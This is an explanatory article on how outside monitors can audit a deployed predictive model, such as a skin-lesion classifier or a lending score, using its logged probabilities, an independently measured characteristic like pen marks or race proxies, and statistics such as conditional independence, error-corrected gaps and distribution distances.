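# Auditing the features of a deployed model from its prediction probabilities and an external score

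## What an outside monitor can see

A predictive model takes the description of a case and estimates the probability of some answer. Hospitals run such models on photographs of skin, lenders on loan applications, and courts on defendants' files. The probability often influences a decision about a person, so outsiders have reason to ask what it depends on. A clinic's skin-cancer classifier, for example, might respond to the lesion in the photograph or to the ink a surgeon drew beside it. An outside party can investigate this without access to the model's internals by collecting the model's probabilities, measuring the property of interest on the same cases by some other means, and testing whether the two are statistically related.

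The *operator* is the organisation that runs the deployed model. The *monitor* is an outside party that audits the model, once or repeatedly, without seeing its internals. It could be a newspaper, a university group or a regulator with narrow powers. The *cases* are whatever the model scores, such as lesions, borrowers or essays.

The operator of a model need not have built it. Broward County in Florida used COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, in its criminal justice system, but the company that created COMPAS owns it. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS for racial bias, it got its data from the county through a public records request and got nothing from the company. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) treats this as the realistic setting for an audit. An operator like the county is a customer, and may know little more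 about how the model works than the journalists do.

### Why the internals stay closed

A full inspection would cover the model's code, its architecture (the layout of its computations), its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. Monitors rarely get any of these. Tan and colleagues observe that vendors of commercial risk scores often refuse to allow unrestricted querying of their models, and are even less willing to release the model's form or training data.

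In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write that competition is making AI companies less open, with exceptions such as the partly open Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In their overview of who audits deployed systems, a company's own teams typically see everything, and regulators and trusted third parties see some of the internals. Outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users see only the inputs and outputs.

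Companies give two main reasons for limiting outside access, trade secrets and privacy, and both have some basis. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders who can only query a model can still work out some of its characteristics, extract some of its training data, or train a copy on its answers.

Published documents rarely supply the information an outside monitor lacks, at least in medicine. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that, of 691 AI-enabled devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, 612 had no testing or validation data available online, and only 31 came with the demographic characteristics of study participants. Dermatology Times reported on an assessment of 38 skin-cancer apps, of which only 21% described including diverse skin tones in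 their training data. A monitor who suspects that surgeons' ink was common in a training set's melanoma images will usually have no way to check.

### The record

What the monitor can have is a file with one row per case. A row holds up to four things:

- the input, meaning whatever the model received (a photograph, a text, a line of a table), or as much of it as the monitor can get;
- the prediction probability *p*, the number between 0 and 1 that the model put out for that case;
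- the external score *s*, the monitor's own measurement of the characteristic, made without the model;
- the outcome *y*, the true answer the model tries to predict, where the monitor knows it.

The input and *p* come from the operator or from someone who dealt with the operator, and the monitor supplies *s*. For pen marks, the monitor can get *s* simply by having people look at the images. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, went through a public collection of 25,331 skin images and found ink marks on 621 of them without using any classifier's predictions.

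The outcome is the information a monitor is least likely to have. A biopsy shows whether a lesion was a melanoma, but doctors do not biopsy every lesion. A lender never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

Tan and colleagues work from nearly the same file, which they call the *audit data*. It contains risk scores, outcomes, and some or all of the inputs. They warn that the cases in the file may differ from those the developer trained on, and that the file may lack inputs the model had. Both warnings apply here too. Their statistical test for missing inputs indicated that ProPublica's COMPAS data probably lacked at least one key input.

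Some models output a score that is not a probability. The Chicago Police Department's score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, for instance, runs into the hundreds. Tan and colleagues found that the score barely rose with the actual rate of shootings below 350 and climbed sharply above it. Before modelling the score, they fitted a curve to bring it into line with the outcomes. A monitor who wants to get a *p* from such a score has to do something similar, which requires known outcomes.

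A monitor can get records from *logged outputs* or through *query access*. Both produce rows with the same columns, but only query access lets the monitor choose the inputs. Logged outputs are predictions the model has already made in ordinary use, so if the clinic saw no benign lesion with a pen mark that month, the file has none. Query access is the ability to submit chosen inputs and receive the model's outputs. For example, the monitor can submit a photograph of a lesion, add a purple mark next to the lesion, submit the photograph again and compare the two outputs.

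The usual auditing terms don't clearly describe a monitor that has a model's logged outputs but cannot query it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model through an external interface and observe its outputs without inspecting its internals, and adds that most current third-party evaluations have this kind of access. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) has a finer scale of seven levels. At level 1 the auditor cannot call the model and works largely from checklists. From level 2 upwards the auditor can always call it, and further levels add the training inputs, then the outcomes, then control of the parameters, up to full disclosure. ProPublica's file falls between the first two levels. It contained real scores and outcomes, which is much more than a checklist, but gave no way to obtain new scores.

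An outside monitor cannot always see even *p*. A risk-scoring model outputs it directly, but a chatbot returns text, and the monitor has to request the probabilities behind its words (log-probabilities) separately. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes these as grey-box access, one step above black-box, and Goyal and colleagues also place them one level above access to the output alone. A later section covers how much each kind of access improves an audit.

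### What "feature" means

People who discuss these audits talk about the "features" a model uses, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In work on tabular data, a feature is an input column. The Chicago data had 16 columns, and the police said their model used eight. Race and sex were among the other eight. Tan and colleagues trained a *mimic model*, a readable model that reproduces another model's outputs, on all 16 columns. It gave weight to the eight the police had named and none to the rest. Whether a model uses a feature in this sense has a definite answer, which anyone with the model's specification could look up.

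Photographs and texts don't have columns of named features. The input to an image classifier is a grid of pixel values, none of which is "pen mark" or "asymmetry". Here a feature is something people can name and recognise in the input as a whole. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler allow any function of the input to count as a feature, and one of theirs is the symmetry of a skin lesion. Their method works the same way whether the investigator computes the feature's value from the image or knows it from another source. They point out that if two features carry exactly the same information on different scales, as a lesion's diameter and its logarithm do, no test of this kind can show which one the model uses.

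The third meaning is information that other inputs carry. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give redlining as the classic case. The lending process explicitly excluded race but used the applicant's zip code, which reveals a lot about race in a segregated city. The zip code is then a *proxy*, a variable that carries information about another and can stand in for it. Adler and colleagues say that race has an indirect influence on such decisions, even though it is not an input.

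An operator can truthfully deny using a feature in the first sense without settling whether it is used in the third. The Chicago finding confirms that the score did not use the race column, but the list of the eight columns it did use does not show whether they carry information about race.

From here on, *characteristic* means a property of a case that people can name, such as a visible pen mark, a writing style or an age group. This is the second meaning, and the monitor's *s* measures it. "Input column" and "proxy" refer to the other two meanings.

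### Association, use and conditional independence

There is an *association* between *p* and *s* when they have any statistical relation in the collected records, such as marked lesions tending to get higher probabilities than unmarked ones. An association is a property of the records, and a monitor with enough of them can establish it.

A model *uses* a characteristic if changing only that characteristic in the input would change the model's output. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They took generated images of plain skin and added blue and purple dots like the ones dermatologists draw before a biopsy. They then compared the probability of "malignant" that OpenFlamingo, an openly available image-and-text model, gave before and after. On darker skin, the dots had an effect with every prompt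 the researchers used. On lighter skin, they had an effect only when the prompt contained no worked examples. A model can therefore use a characteristic in some cases and settings but not in others.

Under this definition, a lender's model that receives zip codes but no race column does not use race, because the input contains no race value to change. It uses a proxy for race, which may be just as objectionable. The definition also requires changing the characteristic alone, which is harder for some characteristics than for others. Adding a pen mark to an image leaves the lesion unchanged, but Reimers and colleagues note that making a symmetric lesion asymmetric means repainting much of the image, which also alters the lesion's area, average colour and border length, and that there are countless ways to do it.

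An association between a feature and a model's predictions does not establish that the model uses the feature, as a separate section explains. *Conditional independence* helps connect association to use. Two quantities are conditionally independent, given a third, if they are unrelated among cases that share the same value of the third.

Suppose a commuter keeps a diary for 100 days. She notes whether her neighbour is carrying an umbrella and whether the bus is late. On the 36 umbrella days the bus is late 16 times, or 44%. On the other 64 days it is late 14 times, or 22%. The umbrella and the late bus are clearly associated. Now she sorts the diary by weather:

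| Weather | Umbrella: late buses | No umbrella: late buses |
|---|---|---|
| Rain (40 days) | 15 of 30 | 5 of 10 |
| Dry (60 days) | 1 of 6 | 9 of 54 |

The bus is late half the time when it rains and one time in six when it is dry, whether or not there is an umbrella. Lateness and umbrellas are therefore conditionally independent given the weather, which means that someone who knows the weather learns nothing more about the bus from the umbrella.

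In an audit, *p* takes the place of the late bus, *s* the umbrella and *y* the weather. Conditional independence of *p* and *s* given *y* means that, for every threshold *t*,

$$P(p \le t \mid s, y) = P(p \le t \mid y).$$

The condition covers the whole distribution of predictions, so equal averages are not enough to meet it. Marked and unmarked melanomas could both have an average prediction of 0.70, with the marked ones all near 0.70 and the unmarked ones split between 0.50 and 0.90. In that case *p* and *s* would still be related.

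### The worked example

The remaining sections use an invented example, with numbers chosen to be easy to follow. A classifier estimates the probability of melanoma for each of 1,000 skin lesions, of which 200 are melanomas and 800 are benign. A surgeon's pen mark is visible on 120 of the melanomas and 160 of the benign lesions. The operator runs either Model A, which ignores the marks, or Model B, which responds to them.

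| Lesions | Number | Model A: mean *p* | Model B: mean *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, pen mark visible | 120 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Melanoma, no pen mark | 80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Benign, pen mark visible | 160 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Benign, no pen mark | 640 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In the monitor's file, *s* is 1 if a mark is visible and 0 if not, and *y* is 1 for melanoma and 0 for benign. Both models have an average prediction of 0.70 over all 200 melanomas and 0.10 over all 800 benign lesions, so comparing average predictions by diagnosis would not distinguish them. The example also assumes that, within a diagnosis, marked and unmarked lesions differ only in the ink, which may not be true of real lesions.

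A real classifier has behaved much like Model B. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The investigators photographed the same 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, with and without violet surgical ink. The ink raised the network's melanoma probabilities and lowered its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly classed as benign, from 84.1% to 45.8%. The investigators suggest that melanomas in the training images may have carried marks more often than other lesions, which would have taught the network to treat ink as a sign of cancer. The invented example exaggerates how common ink is, since 28% of its lesions have a mark, compared with about 2.5% of the images that Wegley and colleagues examined.

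Those investigators could photograph each lesion twice, but the monitor in the example has only the file of 1,000 rows and does not know which model produced it. Marks are three times as common on the melanomas as on the benign lesions, so even a model that ignores ink will tend to give marked lesions higher probabilities. The monitor has to work out whether the ink affects *p*, or whether *p* is higher on marked lesions only because more of them are melanomas.

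## Scoring the characteristic independently of the model

The monitor needs a value of *s* for each of the 1,000 lesions before it can test how ink relates to *p*. The example has so far assumed that these values are correct. In practice, a person or a program has to judge whether each photograph shows a pen mark, and will sometimes be wrong. How much these errors distort the result depends on how many there are, and even more on whether they are related to *p*.

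### Human raters

The simplest way to get *s* is to give people the photographs and written instructions, and have them record yes or no. They should not see *p*, since a rater who knows that *p* is 0.9 for a lesion may look harder for ink. To check reliability, the monitor has two or more people rate the same cases and compares their answers.

Raw agreement is misleading when a characteristic is rare, because two raters who almost always answer "no" will agree on almost everything. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

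$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often the raters disagree, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if their answers were shuffled at random among the cases. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers.

Suppose two raters each spot 80% of the real marks (a *sensitivity* of 0.8) and answer "no" for 90% of the unmarked lesions (a *specificity* of 0.9). If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 78% of the 1,000 lesions. Shuffled answers would agree on 58%, so alpha is only about 0.47.

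Agreement between raters can be this low in real projects. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used labels from 66 annotators who marked where news articles and party manifestos appealed to values such as security or achievement. Alpha was 0.486 overall, before curators reviewed the labels, and between 0.340 and 0.680 for single languages. Only 30% of the French and English sentences ended up with a value, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones. Because a separate team labelled each language, the labels can't show how much of that difference comes from the texts and how much from the teams. A monitor can avoid this problem by assigning cases to raters at random.

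Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, for example if they all mistake blue-grey pigment for ink. To catch such errors, the monitor needs more reliable labels for a subsample, such as labels from the clinic that drew the marks.

Expert labels are scarce because they are expensive. SkinCon has only a few thousand skin images, which clinicians labelled for 48 visual concepts. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) introduces a collection five times larger, partly by using a language model to turn experts' written descriptions into labels. This saves the experts' time, but the language model can introduce mistakes.

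### Measuring software

A formula is enough to score some characteristics. For example, a script can count the violet pixels outside a lesion's border, and a text-analysis program can calculate the percentage of an essay's words that are first-person pronouns. The monitor can use the resulting number directly or convert it to a yes or no with a threshold.

Such software always gives the same output for the same image, so running it twice doesn't measure its accuracy. The monitor has to compare the software's output with people's answers on a subsample to calculate its sensitivity and specificity. The violet-pixel script, for instance, would miss black ink and might count a bluish lesion as ink. On the other hand, a fixed formula has no training data, so its errors can't come from training on the same images as the audited model.

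### Image-text models

Nobody has a formula for "ulcerated" or "dome-shaped". For characteristics like these, a monitor can use a model trained on images and their captions. One part of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, *h*, and another part turns a phrase into a list of the same length, *c*. Training pushes the lists of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Afterwards the monitor can type in a phrase such as "purple pen marking" and score every image by the similarity of the two lists:

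$$s = \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h\rVert \, \lVert c\rVert}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. It isn't a probability, and the monitor has to choose a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no.

Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford applied this method to dermatology with MONET, which they described in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. They trained it on 105,550 image-text pairs from PubMed articles and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) reports that board-certified dermatologists verified its annotations, and that it did about as well as models trained on small sets of hand-labelled images. The team then used MONET to score the more than 70,000 close-up images in the ISIC collection, which many developers use for training. Few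 people would label that many images by hand. The scores showed that lesions with an orange sticker next to them were mostly benign, perhaps because doctors often used the stickers on children.

MONET's scores are far from perfect, though. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the characteristic scores higher than one without it; guessing gives 0.5. *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.69 for MONET on Derm7pt, a collection labelled for the signs in a melanoma checklist. The paper's own model, trained on a million image-text pairs, did no better there. The paper also examines the ten images that each model scored highest for each of rulers, nails, hair and markers, and finds that MONET had trouble with faint rulers and with nails. This check can expose false positives, but it can't reveal the marks a model misses.

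*Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports a much higher AUROC on Derm7pt (0.910) than Yan and colleagues found for MONET, but they tested MONET without any training on that collection, so the two figures may not be comparable.

A score can also respond to something other than the characteristic it is meant to measure. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) checks for this in pathology. For each of 200 concepts, it takes images known to show the concept and counts how many concepts' scores pick out those images with an AUROC of at least 0.65. A monitor could do the same with pen marks and rulers. If the "pen mark" score also picks out images with rulers, a relation between that score and *p* might be due to rulers.

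### Language models as raters

For text, a language model can replace the human rater. The monitor puts the text and a definition of the characteristic into a prompt and asks for a label. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) summarises early comparisons, in which language models matched or beat paid crowdworkers on fairly objective tasks, such as picking out names, but struggled where the labels required specialist vocabulary or an understanding of context.

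In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how such labels affect the conclusions people draw from them. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared the conclusions with those from the human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. Newer models probably mislabel less, but that may reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion less than one would hope, because a model's labelling performance accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in that risk, and the type of task for 21%.

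They also showed that someone could cheat by choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt, and so get a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect. An operator who dislikes an audit's findings will raise this possibility, so a monitor should fix its model and prompt before it sees any *p*, and publish both.

Yeste and Rosso measured the error rates of model-based raters. They trained a text classifier to detect 19 values and compared its labels with the experts' on 14,569 sentences it had not seen. At the default threshold of 0.5, it found 39% fewer mentions of the values than the experts had. At the threshold that gave the best score on the standard benchmark, it found 28% too many. When they set each value's threshold so that the classifier labelled as many sentences as the annotators on a separate sample, the total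 came within 1%, with the same benchmark score. Gemma-2-9B, the best of four small language models they tried, was off by 54% to 86%, depending on the setup.

### When errors are unrelated to the prediction

A correct total still leaves individual cases wrong, and the monitor needs to know what those cases do to the gap in *p*. Take a yes/no score and a group of lesions with the same diagnosis. Let $m_1$ be the average *p* of the lesions that really have a mark, and $m_0$ the average of those that don't. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of the rater's "yes" answers that are right, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of its "no" answers that are right. If the mistakes are unrelated to *p*, the lesions with a "yes" have an average *p* of

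$$\text{PPV}\, m_1 + (1-\text{PPV})\, m_0$$

and those with a "no" have an average of

$$(1-\text{NPV})\, m_1 + \text{NPV}\, m_0.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (m_1 - m_0)\,(\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1).$$

Model B gives the 120 marked melanomas an average of 0.76 and the 80 unmarked ones 0.61, a true gap of 0.15. A rater with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would sort them like this:

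| Rater's answer | Really marked | Not marked | Model B: mean *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (104) | 96 | 8 | 0.748 |
| No (96) | 24 | 72 | 0.648 |

The PPV is 96/104, or 0.92, and the NPV is 72/96, or 0.75. The factor is therefore 0.67, and the gap shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.10.

For the same rater, the factor changes with how common the characteristic is, so a rater that seems accurate can be nearly useless for a rare characteristic. Among the benign lesions, where one in five has a mark, the same rater's factor is 0.61, and Model B's gap of 0.10 becomes 0.06. If only 2.5% of lesions had marks, as in the public collection that Wegley and colleagues examined, most of the rater's "yes" answers would be wrong. The factor would then fall to 0.16, and a gap of 0.15 would become 0.025.

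A slightly different formula applies when the monitor reverses the comparison and measures how common marks are among lesions with high and low *p*. Yeste and Rosso, who compare how often a value appears in different groups of texts, use the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. For this rater, that is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If *s* is a number, such as a darkness score, random error in *s* flattens the line that relates *p* to *s*. When half the variance of the score is noise, the slope halves.

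All of these errors push the result towards zero. Model A has no gap within a diagnosis, so multiplying by 0.67 leaves its result at zero. If a monitor has good reason to think its errors are unrelated to *p*, it can therefore trust a clear gap, but when it finds no gap, the errors may be hiding a real one.

### When errors follow the prediction

Often there is no such reason. Suppose the monitor scores ink with an image model trained on the same photographs as the classifier, and most of the marked lesions in them were melanomas. The image model may have learned to report ink partly because a lesion looks like a melanoma, which also raises the classifier's *p*.

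This can produce a gap where none exists. Suppose half of the marked melanomas and half of the unmarked ones look typical and get 0.80 from Model A, while the rest look unusual and get 0.60. The marked and unmarked melanomas still both average 0.70. Suppose also that the rater has the same sensitivity and specificity as before, but all 24 of its misses are unusual-looking melanomas and all 8 of its false alarms are typical ones. The 104 melanomas rated "yes" then average 0.73 and the 96 rated "no" average 0.67. The monitor therefore reports a gap of 0.06, even though Model A does not use ink. Collecting more lesions would only make this false gap look more certain.

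Dividing by 0.67 to undo the usual shrinkage would make this worse, turning 0.06 into nearly 0.10. Yeste and Rosso found the same problem in real data. For one value, concern for others' welfare, their classifier wrongly labelled 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, but only 2.8% of the news sentences that lacked it. Corrections that assumed the same error rates in both kinds of text inflated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9.

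A rater can depend on the audited model even more directly than through shared training data. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) test which concepts matter to an image classifier by computing concept scores from *h*, the internal representation of the image that the classifier also uses to compute its prediction. This suits their purpose of explaining the classifier. A monitor wants to know what is in the photograph, so it should take its scores from a different model, preferably one trained on different images. Operators rarely disclose their training data, so the monitor usually can't be sure that the images differ.

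### Surname and address as a proxy for race

Some characteristics don't appear in the record at all. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, so anyone who wants to check those loans for racial disparities has to estimate it. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It takes a surname and an address and returns a probability for each racial group, using census figures:

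$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race})\,P(\text{surname} \mid \text{race})\,P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Researchers check such estimates against mortgage records, because US law allows mortgage lenders to record the race that applicants report. A US regulator relied on BISG in a case against a car lender, Ally Bank, that ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics objected that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities.

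Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out why that happens. One of their invented examples has two neighbourhoods and two groups of applicants:

| Neighbourhood | Group a: approved | Group b: approved |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 49 of 70 | 24 of 30 |
| Low income | 6 of 30 | 21 of 70 |

The lender approves 55% of group a and 45% of group b, a true gap of 10 points. An auditor who knows only where applicants live assigns each one to the larger group in their neighbourhood, and finds approval rates of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. This method misclassifies 30% of each group. If those errors were unrelated to approval, the measured gap would be only 4 points. But they widen the gap, because the members of group b counted as group a live in the richer neighbourhood, where approvals are common, and the members of group a counted as group b live in the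 poorer one, where approvals are less common.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping the probabilities and using them as weights, so an applicant from the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b. In this example, weighting lowers the estimate to 18 points. With enough data, the weighted estimate is exactly right if race and approval are unrelated among people with the same proxy values. This condition always holds when the proxy variables include every input the model uses, but an outside monitor can rarely arrange that.

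They also tried both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race, using only the census tract as the proxy. Assigning people to groups overestimated the disparities, and weighting underestimated them. A stricter rule, which required a 90% probability to assign an applicant to any group, excluded 63% of the applicants and increased the overestimate.

### Bounds in place of one number

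Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that weighting cannot, in general, recover the gap in decisions between racial groups when the auditor has one file with decisions and proxies and another with race and proxies. Many ways of matching race to decisions fit both files, and they imply different gaps. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range of possible gaps.

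If the auditor knows only the totals in the table above, it can calculate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with them. In the high-income neighbourhood, 70 of 100 applicants belong to group a, and 73 of the 100 were approved. Group b has only 30 applicants there, so group a received at least 43 of the approvals and at most 70. In the low-income neighbourhood, group a received between 0 and 27. Across both neighbourhoods, group a therefore received between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals, and group b received the rest. The gap could be anything from −14 to +94 points.

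This range is wide, but the data don't support a narrower one. A better proxy would narrow it. If the lender had approved everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, the neighbourhood would determine the decision, and the only gap consistent with the totals would be 40 points.

Kallus and colleagues found both situations in real data. For mortgages, with county and income as proxies for race, every range they calculated for the difference between one group and the rest included zero, so they could not tell which group the lenders favoured. They also tested a formula that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, with patients' genetic variants as the proxy for race. These variants are strongly associated with both race and dose. The range was narrow enough to show that the formula was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other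 patients who did.

### Correcting with a hand-checked sample

A monitor with even a small number of trustworthy labels can do much better than bounds. The idea is to use the machine scores on everything, measure how far wrong they are on the hand-checked cases, and subtract the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general method for this that makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the scores. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, develop a version that suits the monitor's problem, where the machine-scored quantity is the characteristic and *p* is known exactly. Their estimate is

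$$\hat\theta = \hat\gamma_{\text{unchecked}} + \left(\hat\theta_{\text{checked}} - \hat\gamma_{\text{checked}}\right),$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the gap computed with the machine's scores and $\hat\theta_{\text{checked}}$ is the gap computed with the hand labels.

Suppose the monitor has a specialist check 60 of the 200 melanomas. Under Model A, with the rater that confuses ink with the look of a melanoma, the gap might be 0.06 for the 140 unchecked melanomas. If the gap for the checked ones is 0.07 with the machine's scores and 0.01 with the specialist's, the corrected estimate is 0.06 + (0.01 − 0.07), or zero. Under Model B, with the rater whose mistakes are unrelated to *p*, the gap might be 0.10 for the unchecked melanomas. If the gap for the checked ones is 0.11 with the machine's scores and 0.16 with the specialist's, the corrected estimate is 0.10 + (0.16 − 0.11), or 0.15. The monitor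 doesn't need to know which kind of error it has, whereas older corrections for measurement error typically assume that the errors are unrelated to the outcome of the analysis, here *p*.

The monitor gets a margin of error by resampling the whole file with replacement many times, repeating the calculation each time, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Kluger and colleagues tried the method on house-price data, with satellite-based estimates in place of some of the true measurements. With 1,500 accurate records out of 40,000, the corrected estimate was close to unbiased and varied less than an estimate from the 1,500 alone. The uncorrected estimate was consistently too high.

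When the machine scores are poor, the basic correction can give a noisier estimate than the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) and Kluger and colleagues address this by giving the machine scores less weight when they are less informative.

The hand-checked cases must be a simple random sample, or at least a sample in which the monitor knows each case's chance of selection. The second option is useful for rare characteristics. If 2.5% of images have ink, a simple random sample of 100 will contain only two or three of them on average, so the monitor should check more of the images that its machine rater flags and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The monitor also must not train or tune the rater on the checked cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that doing so makes the scores look better than they are and the margins of error too narrow.

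The evidence on how well the correction works is mixed. Baumann and colleagues found that methods of this kind brought false positives down to the intended rate, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false positives to about 10%. Yeste and Rosso had better results. When they corrected each language's figures with about 58 of its own annotated documents, they detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for plain counts. With 22 documents per language, the correction still helped on the clear differences, but with 6 it did worse than no correction.

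A specialist might check a hundred images for pen marks in an afternoon. Race is harder to check because the trustworthy label is usually the person's own answer. A monitor that can't ask the borrowers, or find someone who already has, can use only the bounds.

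## Measuring how predictions vary with the characteristic

Once every lesion has an *s*, the monitor can test whether *p* varies with *s*. The measures below use only *p* and *s*, so the monitor can calculate them without knowing any diagnoses. Each measure detects some kinds of relation and misses others. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the monitor's scores are correct.

### The difference in means

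The simplest measure is the average prediction for marked lesions minus the average for unmarked ones:

$$\Delta = \bar p_{s=1} - \bar p_{s=0}$$

In the example, 120 of the 280 marked lesions are melanomas. Model A gives melanomas an average of 0.70 and benign lesions 0.10, so its average on marked lesions is

$$\frac{120 \times 0.70 + 160 \times 0.10}{280} = 0.357.$$

The same calculation gives 0.167 for the 720 unmarked lesions, so the gap is 0.19. Model B's averages are 0.429 and 0.139, a gap of 0.29.

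Model A does not use ink, so the whole gap between its predictions for marked and unmarked lesions comes from the diagnoses. Melanomas make up 43% of the marked lesions, compared with 11% of the unmarked ones.

Could the gap be luck? The standard error says how much it would typically vary from one sample of lesions to another:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{n_0}}$$

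Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of *p* in the two groups, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the group sizes. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the standard error is about 0.02. Model A's gap of 0.19 is about nine times that, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 0.23. Any significance test would correctly rule out chance as the reason marked lesions get higher predictions from Model A, but it wouldn't identify the actual reason. A larger sample wouldn't either. With 100,000 lesions the standard error would fall to 0.002, and the gap would still be 0.19.

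The size of the gap also doesn't show whether a model responds to ink. A perfect classifier, which gave 1 to every melanoma and 0 to every benign lesion, would have a gap of 0.32, larger than Model B's, without responding to ink at all.

Chance produces larger gaps when a characteristic is rare, because the standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If only 25 of the 1,000 lesions had marks, the standard error would be 0.06, and a gap of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but ten photographs of one patient's moles are not. Testing 48 characteristics at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average, even if *p* were unrelated to all of them.

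### The chance of outranking

Another measure is the AUC, which the previous section used (as AUROC) to grade image-text models. Here it is the chance that a marked lesion has a higher *p* than an unmarked one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(p_1 > p_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_1 = p_0) = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}$$

*U* is the Mann-Whitney statistic, the number of pairs in which the marked lesion has the higher *p*, again with ties as half.

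Suppose every lesion gets the average prediction for its diagnosis and marking. There are 280 × 720 = 201,600 pairs of one marked and one unmarked lesion. Under Model A, the marked lesion has the higher prediction in 76,800 pairs and the same prediction in 112,000, so the AUC is 0.66, counting each tie as half. Under Model B, the AUC is 0.94.

Most of that jump comes from broken ties. Model B gives marked benign lesions 0.18 and unmarked ones 0.08, so the marked lesion now ranks higher in all 102,400 of those pairs. A difference of 0.001 would have raised the AUC by the same amount. Real predictions vary within a diagnosis, so the AUC changes less abruptly, but it still measures how consistently one group outranks the other, not by how much.

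The AUC, like the difference in means, can miss a change in spread. In one example from the first section, the marked melanomas all have predictions near 0.70, while the unmarked ones are split evenly between 0.50 and 0.90. The two groups have the same average, and a marked melanoma scores higher than an unmarked one half the time, so the AUC is 0.5.

### Quantiles and whole distributions

To detect a change in spread, the monitor can sort each group by *p* and compare lesions at the same relative position, such as the 10th percentile of each. Let $Q_1(u)$ and $Q_0(u)$ be the predictions at position *u* in the two groups. The average absolute gap is the Wasserstein-1 distance:

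$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \lvert Q_1(u) - Q_0(u)\rvert \, du$$

For the melanomas just described, the marked ones are 0.20 higher in the bottom half and 0.20 lower in the top half, so the distance is 0.20. The true distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In a finite sample, the measured distance will be above zero by chance alone, so the monitor should compare it with the distances obtained after shuffling *s* among the cases.

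Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, proposed a version of this measure for monitoring deployed models, which they call quantile demographic drift (QDD). It divides each group into equal-sized bins by rank and takes the difference in means for each bin *b*:

$$\text{QDD}_b = \bar p_{1,b} - \bar p_{0,b}$$

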